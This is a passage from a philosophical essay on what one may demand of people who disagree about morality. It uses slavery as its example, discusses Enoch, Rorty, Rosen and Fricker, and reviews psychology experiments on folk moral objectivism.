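No one can now argue with an ancient Greek who never asked whether slavery was just. If the woman had lived in 1830 and known a planter, she might have wanted several things from him, including agreement. Thinking him mistaken would not by itself have entitled her to demand that he change his mind. She would also have needed a premise about how to treat people who disagree, and whether any such premise is true depends on what she demands.

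### Four demands

She might demand any of these:

- that he stop holding slaves
- that he believe slavery is wrong
- that he feel its wrongness, perhaps as pity for the people he owns or shame at owning them
- that he answer for it, by explaining himself, apologising, making amends or accepting punishment

A person can meet one of these demands and fail another. Thomas Jefferson wrote that slavery was wrong and went on owning people. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he will go to hell for helping the runaway slave Jim, but cannot bring himself to betray him.

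Abolition laws made the first demand. The British Act of 1833 required owners in most of the colonies to free their slaves after some years of compulsory "apprenticeship". It did not require owners to say that slavery was wrong, nor did it punish them for having owned slaves. Parliament paid them £20 million in compensation. A state can enforce such a law strictly and still leave people completely free to believe what they like. It can free a trafficker's captives and send him to prison while allowing him to keep arguing that slavery is good.

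Beliefs still matter to people who care only about conduct. After the American Civil War, several Southern states passed "Black Codes" that pushed many freed people back into plantation labour. Legislators who had really changed their minds about slavery would hardly have passed such laws. But a court order can only make someone say he agrees, not make him believe it. Masters have forced that sort of agreement from slaves too. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin quotes the remark that "the triumph of despotism is to force the slaves to declare themselves free". He adds that slaves might declare it sincerely and still be slaves.

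Persuasion avoids this difficulty because it gives the other person reasons and leaves the verdict to him. Schools go further, since pupils have to attend. Berlin accepts that compulsory education restricts freedom, and says we justify it because ignorance or a barbarian upbringing would be worse. A teacher may therefore tell her pupils that slavery was wrong and require them to know what happened on the slave ships. If she also marks down a pupil who isn't convinced, she will mostly teach him to lie. The Virginia college president who defended slavery could have claimed the same right to teach what he believed, so the right is safe only where pupils can also hear the other side.

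Demanding that others share a moral belief is easiest to justify when they hold public office. A labour inspector has to decide which farms to visit and whose story to trust, and he cannot do that just by following rules. If he thinks some people are fit only for forced labour, his employers may reasonably refuse to keep him on. He loses a post he had no right to, but he remains free to think what he likes.

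Feelings are even harder to command than beliefs. Yet on Hume's account, someone who feels nothing against slavery does not fully condemn it, so a sentimentalist who wants a planter to share her judgement must also want him to share a feeling. Instead of demanding that feeling, she can reasonably ask him to listen to a former slave or look at the quarters behind his house. He can choose to do these things, and they may change what he feels.

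### Enoch's argument about compromise

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that how people ought to behave in a moral dispute shows something about what moral judgements are. He makes this argument in *How Objectivity Matters* and in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather see a film and the other would rather play tennis. Neither should simply insist, and they ought to take turns or toss a coin. But if they disagree about the way to somebody's house, and one of them knows the road better and is right, she may insist on her route.

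Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, quote the principle that Enoch draws from the first case and calls Impartiality. Where a conflict is due to mere preferences, "an impartial egalitarian solution is called for", and standing one's ground is morally wrong. Enoch's own moral example is about causing serious pain to dogs. Suppose instead that an abolitionist and a planter have to settle the laws of a new territory together:

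1. If people who must act together differ only in their preferences, they ought to settle the matter by an impartial compromise.
2. If moral judgements are only preferences, the abolitionist and the planter differ only in their preferences.
3. So if moral judgements are only preferences, the two of them ought to compromise, perhaps by allowing slavery in half the territory.
4. But the abolitionist has no duty to compromise with the planter over slavery.
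5. So moral judgements are not only preferences.

The American Congress made a deal like this in 1820, when it admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one and drew a line dividing the land to the west. Enoch can allow that someone might accept such a deal to avoid a war, because he accepts that the consequences of standing one's ground are sometimes too bad. But he denies that fairness requires the abolitionist to give the planter half the territory, as it requires the tennis player to give her friend a turn at choosing.

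Enoch directs the argument against expressivism and against theories that make moral truth depend on people's responses, so it threatens both Blackburn's view and Hume's. He does not think it establishes his own full-blown realism. He also grants that some conflicts of preference require nobody to compromise, and that equally well-informed people should often compromise about facts.

Manne and Sobel think these exceptions weaken Enoch's argument more than he admits. A man with two watches does not owe one to somebody who has none and wants both. A person who hopes Syracuse will beat Cornell at lacrosse need not become indifferent on meeting a Cornell supporter. People do face pressure to compromise when they need to act together, but this is true in moral disputes as well. Suppose two rescuers can save a child only by cooperating, and each thinks a different method would be slightly better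 morally. They should toss a coin to choose the method and then save the child.

Manne and Sobel suggest that a person may stand her ground when it is especially important that she get her way, whatever kind of disagreement caused the conflict. In one of their cases, the two friends are going to do volunteer work, and disagree about whether it is morally better to help struggling film-makers or to teach tennis to troubled teenagers. This is a moral disagreement, but insisting would be just as unreasonable as it was over the film. In another, one friend wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog. He agrees that this is wrong, which is why it appeals to him. Only the friends' preferences conflict, but the other friend plainly shouldn't settle the matter by tossing a coin.

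These cases make it hard to believe that whether one may refuse to compromise depends on whether the disagreement is moral. Slavery is important enough that anyone, including an expressivist, may refuse to compromise over it. But the planter will say that his fortune is important too. Manne and Sobel have in mind impersonal importance as well as importance to a particular person, and they leave open whether defenders of every theory that Enoch attacks are entitled to appeal to the impersonal kind. A sentimentalist therefore still has to explain why the slaves' freedom matters more than the planter's income. Hume would say that it matters more from the common point of view.

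A sentimentalist can also answer Enoch more directly. His principle of Impartiality is itself a moral principle, and she may hold another, that nobody should compromise with cruelty. Her principle applies equally to the friend who wants to torture a dog and has no moral opinion to defend, so it doesn't exempt moral preferences from a rule that covers the rest, which Enoch would call ad hoc. In his review of Enoch's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sepielli makes the related point that impartiality rests roughly on the thought that everyone matters, which doesn't imply that every preference does, so "offensive tastes" may deserve little or no weight. One can add that a coin toss between the abolitionist and the planter would not be impartial anyway, because it would ignore the slaves, who have the most to lose.

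A planter could adopt a principle of his own against compromising with abolitionists. Enoch's realism doesn't prevent this either. It permits people to refuse to compromise when they are right and have better grounds than their opponents, and a confident planter will think he meets both conditions.

Even if Enoch is right, he has not shown that anyone may demand that others share a belief. The abolitionist who refuses to share the territory demands that there be no slaves in it, and that demand can be fully met while every planter there still thinks she is wrong.

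### Doubt as a reason for tolerance

Some people who doubt that any morality is valid for everyone conclude that we ought to tolerate what other societies do. Williams called a common version of this "vulgar relativism". *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* gives the argument as he presented it:

1. "Right" means "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" is to be understood in a functional sense, by what the rule does for that society.
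3. So it is wrong to judge the values of another society.

Williams objected that "wrong" in the conclusion is not relative to any society, so the conclusion forbids everyone to judge, including people whose own code tells them to judge and interfere. Anyone who draws it asserts a universal duty of tolerance while denying that there are universal duties. A consistent relativist could say only that judging others is wrong for societies whose codes forbid it. In the nineteenth century the British navy stopped other countries' slave ships off West Africa. If the British moral code of the time approved, a consistent relativist could not object.

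The argument for tolerance does not require relativism. Someone may say that we could be mistaken and should therefore hesitate before imposing our views. This argument doesn't refute itself, as long as she admits that she is offering a moral principle of her own. But we must then weigh it against other principles, such as the principle that people should not be left in slavery.

Doubt about whether slavery is wrong also gives a slaveholder reason to free the people he holds. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) defends the principle of caution in his title and points out that a person who acts while unsure whether the act is wrong takes a moral risk. He mainly discusses killing, including killing animals for food, but the reasoning extends to slavery. A planter who isn't sure whether he may own people risks losing money needlessly if he frees them, but if he keeps them, he risks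 wrongly depriving them of their freedom for life for the sake of profit.

The connection between doubt and tolerance of opinions is much stronger. People who might be wrong need critics, but in the 1830s the defenders of slavery kept abolitionist pamphlets out of the Southern mails. A society that lets people argue for slavery but not practise it is more likely to discover its own mistakes than one that forbids the argument.

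### Why stand for a conviction unflinchingly?

Berlin ended his lecture by quoting the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that a civilised man differs from a barbarian in realising "the relative validity" of his convictions and yet standing for them "unflinchingly". Michael Sandel, a critic of liberalism, asked, "If one's convictions are only relatively valid, why stand for them unflinchingly?" He added that if freedom is just one value among many, it is unclear what anyone can say in defence of a political order built on it.

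The American philosopher Richard Rorty discusses this exchange in his London Review of Books essay *The Contingency of Community*. He thinks the question rests on a bad contrast. If "relatively valid" means that a conviction can be justified only to people who already hold certain other beliefs, then every conviction worth arguing about is relatively valid. The only convictions that can be justified to anybody are platitudes and truths of logic or mathematics, which nobody needs courage to stand by.

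Or it might mean that a conviction can't be justified even to everyone whose reason or conscience is uncorrupted. Rorty replies that this assumes each person has a built-in ability to detect truth or righteousness, which prejudice and passion can overwhelm. He doesn't believe people have this ability, and he thinks that without it there is no higher standard by which the liberal's convictions could turn out to be *merely* relative, just as there is no blasphemy for someone who doesn't believe in God.

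Rorty therefore thinks that people can oppose cruelty wholeheartedly without a foundation that would convince everyone. His position also limits what they may demand, because he says that in a liberal society "anything goes" in words and persuasion, as opposed to deeds and force. Gaskill, in *Rorty against Rorty*, reads Rorty's central aim as stopping people from invoking God, Reason or physics to make others shut up. On this view, the abolitionist may use the law against the planter's conduct but must try to talk him out of his opinions.

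Rorty is right that a person can reasonably act on a conviction without first persuading everyone else of it. It would be strange for an abolitionist to care less about flogging because she had met one man she could not persuade with any argument.

Sandel's question is harder to dismiss when both sides are firm. The planter can be unflinching too, and a critic in Forma de Vida complains that Rorty's view seems to leave people equally free to take a fascist stand in public life. Rorty can condemn the fascist only in terms the fascist rejects, though that may be the best anyone can do. But Rorty weakens his position by saying that a liberal society is content to call "true" whatever comes out of free discussion. If a free discussion among well-informed people endorsed slavery, an abolitionist would want to say they were wrong, and she shouldn't have to wait for another discussion to say so.

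He also raises, but does not settle, the practical question of whether people would be less cruel if they stopped worrying about absolute validity, or whether they need that worry to stay firm enough to defend the weak. The history of slavery gives no clear answer, because many abolitionists and many slaveholders believed they were doing God's will.

Berlin has a fuller answer to Sandel than the line from Schumpeter suggests. Earlier in the lecture he says that nobody can genuinely believe in a minimum of individual liberty without taking an absolute stand on it. He speaks of "absolute barriers to the imposition of one man's will on another", and grounds them in human nature as it has developed through history. People have accepted these rules so long and so widely, he thinks, that following them is part of what we mean by a normal human being. His examples of breaking them include torture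 and the massacre of minorities. His account has trouble with slavery, though slavery seems a clear case of imposing one man's will on another. Almost every culture once accepted it, so a rule against it can't owe its authority to long and wide acceptance. Berlin would need to say that the rule was grounded in human nature before most people accepted it.

### Blame for the slaveholders of the past

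Williams describes a "queasy liberal" who has much in common with the woman. He thinks that a correct morality must apply to everyone. If liberalism is correct, he reasons, everyone in the past ought to have been a liberal, and since they weren't, they must have been "bad, or stupid, or something on those lines". He sees that this is a foolish thing to think about most of the human race, and concludes that liberalism can't be correct. Williams advises him to give up the belief that a correct morality must apply to everyone, but the liberal could instead give up the inference from "they did wrong" to "they were bad or stupid".

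Rosen thinks the Sumerian lord did wrong but shouldn't be the object of our anger, and he explains why the inference fails. *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen 2003) defends the principle that a person who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if he is to blame for the ignorance. Rosen's earlier notes illustrate this with a walker who strays onto private land after watching carefully for signs. The walker could have checked the property records at the town office, but nobody expects him to, so he isn't to blame. Rosen thinks moral ignorance excuses in the same way, so he contrasts the lord with Jefferson, who had the case against slavery in front of him.

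Rosen's excuse for the lord would also apply to people alive today. He asks us to imagine discovering a traditional slaveholding society now. We would have to decide what to do about it, and might well intervene, but he thinks it would still be a mistake to blame its members if they had never encountered an objection to slavery.

The principle has some uncomfortable results. Rosen applies it to an American father of about 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he takes seriously thinks that way. Rosen holds that the father is blameless and that his daughters ought to forgive him, even though their resentment is natural. By the same reasoning, slaves whose children the lord had just sold ought to have forgiven him, which is a great deal to ask.

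Guerrero doubts that the slaveholder is clearly blameless. We don't know whether he never thought about slavery, reached the wrong answer, or remained undecided. Nor do we know whether he would have acted differently if he had known that slavery was wrong. If he would have kept his slaves anyway, he acted *in* ignorance but not *from* it, because his ignorance doesn't explain why he kept them. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Elizabeth Harman (2011) goes further and argues that many people are to blame for wrongs they sincerely believed permissible, even if they formed their beliefs with proper care.

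Michele Moody-Adams suspects that much of the ignorance was not innocent. Benson's *Culture and Responsibility* describes her view that people often display *affected ignorance*, choosing not to know something important that they could easily have known. Free Greeks lived comfortably off slavery, so they had a motive not to question it. She also denies that a culture can be blamed instead, since a culture continues only because individuals choose to carry it on. And she warns that excusing our ancestors lets us think better of our own heritage than we should.

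Benson agrees that people excuse past wrongdoers too readily, but he thinks some of them couldn't be expected to know better. Aristotle investigated slavery even though he had every incentive not to. He may have got it wrong because slavery hid the evidence, since an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves would have seen little of what they could do. Benson's better example is a Greek slave brought up to think of himself as somebody else's equipment, who accepts slavery as a fact of life. It would be absurd to say that he chose not to know slavery was wrong, or to demand that he work it out.

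The example of the slave shows that moral ignorance can be innocent. Aristotle has a weaker claim to innocence, because a man can investigate a question and still make sure of reaching the answer that suits him. Aristotle considered his opponents' objection but, unlike Brisbane, found a way to justify keeping his slaves. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* argues similarly that widespread ignorance often comes from the exercise of vice, and that the resulting acts are then blameworthy however many people share the ignorance.

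Fricker excuses ignorance that comes from a person's place in history, but not ignorance that is merely personal. She imagines a schoolmaster a few decades ago who caned boys, without cruelty, because everyone then considered caning part of good discipline. She thinks he did something bad but isn't to blame. A colleague who saw that caning was brutal and did it anyway is to blame, and so is a schoolmaster today who can't see that it is brutal when everybody around him can. Unlike Rosen, she would not excuse this last man even if he had thought about the matter as carefully as he could.

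She describes a response between blame and silence, which she calls moral-epistemic disappointment. It suits a person who held on to the routine view when a better one was already available. By this test, the Sumerian lord deserves neither blame nor disappointment, Jefferson deserves blame, and Aristotle deserves at least disappointment.

Blaming the living has a further purpose, which brings back the demand for agreement. In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), Fricker treats blame that one person communicates to another as the basic kind, and argues that its point is to bring their moral understandings closer together. Fricker (2016) explains in *Featured Philosop-her* that it can remind a wrongdoer of a reason she already recognises, or bring her to recognise one she doesn't. The second process, which Williams had identified, works by treating her as if she already had the reason. If she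 wants the blamer's respect, she may come to have that reason. A planter who cared what his abolitionist cousin thought of him might have changed in this way. The planter who wants nobody in Boston to admire him would not, though the abolitionist can still take his slaves away. Williams thought that blaming such a person expresses a fantasy of changing him.

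## What experiments show about ordinary moral belief

When the woman calls slavery objectively wrong, her friends may hear a demand that they agree, whether or not she is entitled to make one. Psychologists have asked children, students and thousands of online volunteers how they understand such claims and whether they regard their own moral judgements as objective or universal.

### Two questions and what each can detect

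The older question is about universality. In the kind of experiment that the psychologist Elliot Turiel made famous, a participant says that an act is wrong, and the experimenter asks whether it would still be wrong where everyone accepts it. Zijlstra's *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measurement* recounts that even young children distinguish hitting someone from talking out of turn. People tend to think that hitting is wrong in other countries too, but that a rule about talking holds only where somebody has made it. A "yes" shows that the participant applies her judgement to people who don't share it, but not what she thinks the judgement is based on.

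Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, objected that earlier researchers had asked only about the scope of moral standards, whereas objectivity concerns their source. They expected that people who think moral standards are universal would usually think them objective too, but they wanted to measure objectivity separately. They therefore asked whether, when two people disagree about a moral claim, one of them must be mistaken.

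The table shows how people with different theories should answer both questions about slavery. A speaker relativist goes by the moral code of the person speaking, and an agent relativist by the code of the person acting.

| | Would slavery still be wrong where everyone accepts it? | If people from two cultures disagree about it, must one be mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Realist who condemns all slavery | Yes | Yes |
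| Follower of Hume | Yes | Yes |
| Quasi-realist who condemns all slavery | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker relativist whose code condemns all slavery | Yes | No |
| Agent relativist | No | Yes |
| Error theorist | No | Yes |

The question about disagreement identifies speaker relativists better than it identifies believers in strict objectivity. Followers of Hume and quasi-realists answer "yes" without thinking that the wrongness of slavery is part of the fabric of the world. Sousa and colleagues observe that even an error theorist can answer "yes", because he thinks that anyone who calls slavery wrong is mistaken. Experimenters usually describe a "yes" as objectivist, so their results about "objectivism" concern objectivity in this fairly weak sense.

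### How objective people take moral claims to be

Goodwin and Darley gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and asked them to mark each as true, false or an opinion. Then they told each student that somebody else had disagreed with a few of the answers. A statement scored 3 if the student had marked it true or false and thought the other person was surely mistaken, 1 if the student had marked it an opinion and thought neither of them had to be mistaken, and 2 if the answers were mixed. The averages were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, with 76 people, ethical statements scored about as high as factual ones. But most participants in that experiment judged a factual statement about human evolution, which is more controversial than a statement about Boston's latitude.

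Responses varied a great deal around these averages. In the first experiment, 68% of the students who judged the statement that opening fire on a crowd is bad marked it as true. The figure was 54% for a statement that conscious racial discrimination is wrong and 2% for one that abortion is permissible. Only 13 of the 50 students put all their ethical statements in the same category. Students tended to be more objectivist about claims they agreed with strongly, but they weren't just reporting confidence, since they also agreed strongly with some statements of taste and still called them opinions. Religion made a difference too. Across the two experiments, the average for ethics was 2.43 among people who did not base their ethics on a divine being and 2.95 among the twelve who did and who would not say that right and wrong could exist without God.

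Philosophers usually defend one theory for the whole of morality. Few of these students held such a theory, but they were not necessarily confused. Someone could think that there is a fact about whether shooting into a crowd is wrong but no single right answer about abortion. Crispin Wright similarly suspected that people can disagree about mercy-killing without either side being at fault.

Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, used slavery as a test case. They asked 384 Americans whether the end of slavery was a good thing, and the average answer was 6.70 on a scale from 1 to 7. Some participants also imagined a friend who thinks slavery is wrong and another person who doesn't, and rated the statement that at least one of the two must be wrong. Agreement averaged only 4.99, where 4 is neutral. Participants also rated whether the claim that slavery is not wrong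 is best described as true or false (1) or as an opinion (7). The average was 3.71, slightly closer to "true or false" than to "opinion".

Many of the Americans in this sample were glad that slavery had ended but would not say that someone who defends it must be mistaken. Either many of them were relativists, or many understood the question in some other way.

### Judges from far away

The woman disagrees with ancient Greeks, and distance in time seems to affect people's answers. Uttich and colleagues described the person who disagreed as either a contemporary or someone from a time when most people shared his view, such as the eighteenth century for slavery. Across slavery, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage, agreement that one person must be wrong averaged 4.84 for the contemporary and 4.62 for the historical figure, a small but statistically reliable drop.

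Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues had found a much larger drop in 2011 by making one of the judges more and more alien. In one of their stories, a man buys a knife and tests it by stabbing a passer-by at random. An American thinks this is wrong and a second judge thinks it is permissible. Participants rated, again out of 7, the claim that at least one judge must be mistaken. According to Sousa and colleagues, the average was 5.4 when the second judge was also American, 4.4 when he came from an isolated people in the Amazon, and 3.2 when he was an extraterrestrial with a psychology quite unlike ours. Sarkissian's team concluded that many people have relativist leanings, which appear once they think seriously about radically different ways of life.

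Sousa and colleagues suspected that participants were imagining an alien who had misunderstood the stabbing, perhaps supposing that the passer-by had consented or was being punished, and who was therefore judging a different act. They repeated the experiment with 615 people, using an alien species, the Pentars, who live only to reshape objects into perfect pentagons. The pattern was the same, with averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. Participants' agreement that the second judge understood the victim's wish not to be hurt also fell, from 5.7 to 4.5 to 3.4.

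But misunderstanding seems to account for only part of the drop. After the researchers controlled for two of the assumptions they had measured, answers were still 0.72 lower with the Amazonian judge and 1.11 lower with the alien, about three quarters of the original gap. Participants also reported their assumptions only after answering, so some may have been making sense of an answer they had already given.

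Later experiments by the same team are more convincing, because they varied what participants knew about the judges and the act. In one, 244 people read that the victim of the stabbing was innocent and unwilling, or that a father had killed a healthy child for being unattractive. They could say only the American who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. When both judges were American, 82% said only the one who condemned the act was correct. The figure was 74% when the other judge was Amazonian and 53% when he was an alien who felt no friendship, love, pleasure or pain.

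In the next experiment, 238 people read about aliens with different abilities. If the alien had ordinary human feelings and understood that people hate being stabbed because it hurts, 74% said that only the American was correct. The figure was 70% if the alien understood this but had no such feelings, and 48% if it had neither the feelings nor the understanding. People apparently hesitate to call someone's moral judgement mistaken if he doesn't understand what he is judging. How they regard an ancient slaveholder may therefore depend on whether they think he understood what slavery did to slaves. But even when the alien had both human feelings and this understanding, about a quarter of the participants would not say that only the American was right.

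The last two experiments tested objectivity and universality together. Participants read about Baako, an Amazonian whose society accepts what he does, and an outsider who condemns it. In the second, with 254 people, the outsider called Baako's act wrong "independent of any prevailing cultural norms". 92% sided with the outsider when Baako had suffocated a healthy child for being unattractive, compared with 37% when the child was dying painfully of a contagious disease. 81% sided with the outsider when Baako had stabbed an unwilling man to demonstrate his power, compared with 43% when the stabbing was a rite of passage.

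Sousa and colleagues conclude that people who see a harmful act as unjust regard it as objectively wrong wherever it happens. Their results are good evidence that most people, or at least most Americans who take online surveys, do not defer to other cultures about cruelty. They are weaker evidence about objectivity in the strict sense, because Hume would also have sided with the outsider.

### Whether people keep the two properties apart

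Psychologists have often assumed that believing a moral claim is objective and believing it is universal are parts of a single attitude. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on attitudes that people see as matters of right and wrong, as distinct from attitudes that are merely strong. According to the review, people perceive these convictions as "universally and objectively true". People with stronger moral convictions tend to be more politically active, less tolerant of those who disagree, and more resistant to settling a conflict by an agreed procedure. David Enoch thought that people are often entitled to refuse to compromise over morality. This research suggests that they do refuse, but it can't show that they are entitled to. Because it treats the two beliefs as one attitude, it also can't show which of them makes people unwilling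 to compromise.

Zijlstra tried to separate them by writing 20 statements, four for each of five views: that moral norms apply everywhere, that there are absolute moral rules, that morality comes from God, that it is relative, and that there is no moral truth. The 404 participants rated each statement from 1 to 6. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, found three groups:

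- *Independent Truth* consists of the eight statements of relativism or of the view that there is no moral truth. Zijlstra scored them in reverse, so people who reject them score high.
- *Universal Truth* consists of the eight statements that there are universal or absolute moral norms.
- *Divine Truth* consists of the four statements about God and scripture.

People who scored high on Independent Truth also tended to score high on Universal Truth. The correlation was .66, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect match. The analysis still put the statements in separate groups, and the same three groups fitted the answers of a second sample of about 480 people.

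The two scales also had opposite links with willingness to punish. Zijlstra asked another 480 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they favoured violence in seven situations, such as bombing a terrorist group or hitting a man with the belt he has just used on his dog. Among people who were otherwise alike on the scales, each extra point on Universal Truth went with a rating about 5.9 points higher, and each extra point on Independent Truth with one about 5.6 points lower. Zijlstra suggests that people who believe in universal norms may feel justified in setting others straight, whereas people who believe only that there is a single truth may see wrongdoers as merely misguided. But the simple correlations were .10 and −.12, so neither scale by itself accounts for much more than 1% of the variation in ratings.

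The apparent split between objectivity and universality in ordinary people's beliefs may partly reflect how Zijlstra worded the statements. The Universal Truth statements all assert that there are moral truths or norms of some kind, while the Independent Truth statements are all denials. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, so they will score high on Universal Truth and, because of the reverse scoring, low on Independent Truth. With enough such people, the analysis could find two groups of statements even if everyone has only one belief about the matter. If these people also tend to pick high numbers when the question is about violence, they would help to produce the two scales' opposite links with punishment too.

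The content of the statements adds to the suspicion. The statement that certain acts remain wrong even if no one believes so is close to a definition of objectivity, yet it is strongly connected with Universal Truth (a loading of .74) and almost unconnected with Independent Truth (.01). The Independent Truth scale also includes a denial of universality, the statement that right and wrong differ for people from different cultures. The second sample doesn't help, because it rated the same 20 statements. A better test would include positive and negative statements of each view.

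Uttich and colleagues measured belief in moral objectivity in two ways. They asked participants whether one of two people who disagree must be wrong, and whether moral claims are true or false, as opposed to opinions. The answers correlated at only .27, less than Zijlstra's scales for supposedly different beliefs. Belief that morality improves over time correlated weakly, if at all, with either measure. Uttich and colleagues suggest that people may have several theories about particular moral principles or practices rather than a single theory of morality. If so, whether people are objectivists may depend on which principle or practice they are asked about.

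### What listeners hear in a claim to objectivity

Some philosophers have argued that objectivists ought to be more willing to listen, since they think there is something to find out. Goodwin and Darley suspected the opposite. To test tolerance, Zijlstra asked about 340 people how comfortable they would be with a long-term house guest who disagreed with them about acts such as burning a flag or giving a friend a false alibi. People who scored higher on Independent Truth or Universal Truth were slightly less comfortable, with correlations of −.18 and −.21. When Zijlstra considered the scales together, only Universal Truth predicted discomfort, and it stopped doing so once the analysis included participants' views on whether there was a correct answer and whether the guest was mistaken.

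This suggests that people are uncomfortable living with someone they think is mistaken about morality, but it doesn't show that they demand his agreement. A person can dislike sharing a kitchen with a man who defends slavery and never try to change his mind.

In *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), Moss, Montealegre and colleagues studied how listeners judge people who express objectivist or relativist views. They told 210 people about a man who said either that a moral disagreement can have at most one correct answer or that each side can be correct by its own standards. Participants thought the relativist more tolerant, more empathic and morally better, and preferred him as a neighbour, colleague or friend. In a second study, 200 people rated an objectivist as more serious about morality than a relativist, but also as more likely to think them bad people if they disagreed with him.

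The objectivist had said only that two opposing answers can't both be correct. He had said nothing about how to treat anyone, so listeners inferred the intolerance, much as the woman's friends inferred a demand. In a third study, 440 people judged speakers who agreed or disagreed with them about particular moral issues, and thought the objectivists less tolerant in both cases. But they rated the objectivists' moral character higher than the relativists' when the speakers agreed with them, and lower when the speakers disagreed, so people may mind intolerance less when it supports their own opinions.

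Moss and colleagues propose that people take these stances partly to signal how much disagreement they will tolerate. When 352 people were asked to answer in whatever way would make a good impression on someone, they chose the relativist answer more often if that person disagreed with them about the issue than if the person agreed. But in a final study, telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect on their answers. So there is good evidence that listeners draw conclusions from objectivist language, but less evidence that speakers use it to signal their tolerance for disagreement. The woman may have to tell her friends explicitly that she isn't demanding their agreement.

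### Whether participants understand the questions

Thomas Pölzler in 2018, and Lance Bush and David Moss in 2020, criticised the question about disagreement. The main worry, as Moss and colleagues describe it, is that participants may misunderstand the question, in which case their answers don't reveal what they think about the nature of morality. Moss and colleagues take the worry seriously but think it matters less for their own experiments, which used the question's wording to see how people react to others who express such views.

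Several experiments provide evidence of misunderstanding. One of Sousa and colleagues' participants, explaining a relativist answer, wrote that the two judges had very different belief systems and "both believe their statements to be true". This is a remark about psychology that a firm realist could accept. One of Goodwin and Darley's student participants thought that a person who disagreed about gunfire on a city street might have been picturing police officers trying to catch a criminal. In a supplementary study by Moss and colleagues, speakers said explicitly that their view applied to all moral issues, but 42% of participants still took at least one speaker to be talking about only some.

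People who read the question as one about psychology look more relativist than they are. This would help to explain why so many who were glad that slavery ended would not say that its defender must be mistaken. They may have meant only that a certain upbringing makes an opinion in favour of slavery understandable, which is true of the Greeks but is no defence of them. But clearer questions might not make everyone an objectivist. Moss and colleagues report that in recent research people have judged moral issues to be relative more often than objective, so even the general direction of the findings is in dispute.

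### What surveys can and cannot settle

Even if psychologists solved these problems and found that nine people in ten think slavery is wrong independently of anyone's opinion, that would show only what people think. Before 1700, a survey almost anywhere would have found large majorities in favour of slavery, and people can be as wrong about the nature of moral judgements as about the judgements themselves.

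The answers also fit several theories equally well. Sousa and colleagues leave open whether their participants believed in moral facts. Someone who says that only one of two people who disagree about a stabbing can be right may simply find the other view absurd. She may have no view about whether moral facts exist, just as she can find it absurd to deny that 2 + 2 = 4 without having a view about whether numbers exist.

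Surveys are more relevant to theories about what people mean. Mackie thought that people claim objectivity when they make ordinary moral judgements, and that they are mistaken because there are no objective values. If most people do not claim objectivity, he was wrong to attribute this error to them, though he could still be right that no objective values exist. A speaker relativist has to explain why most of Sousa and colleagues' participants said that only one of two judges from different cultures was correct. Even so, what people say about their words is only indirect evidence of what the words mean. For example, people talked competently about water for thousands of years, even though many of them thought it was an element.
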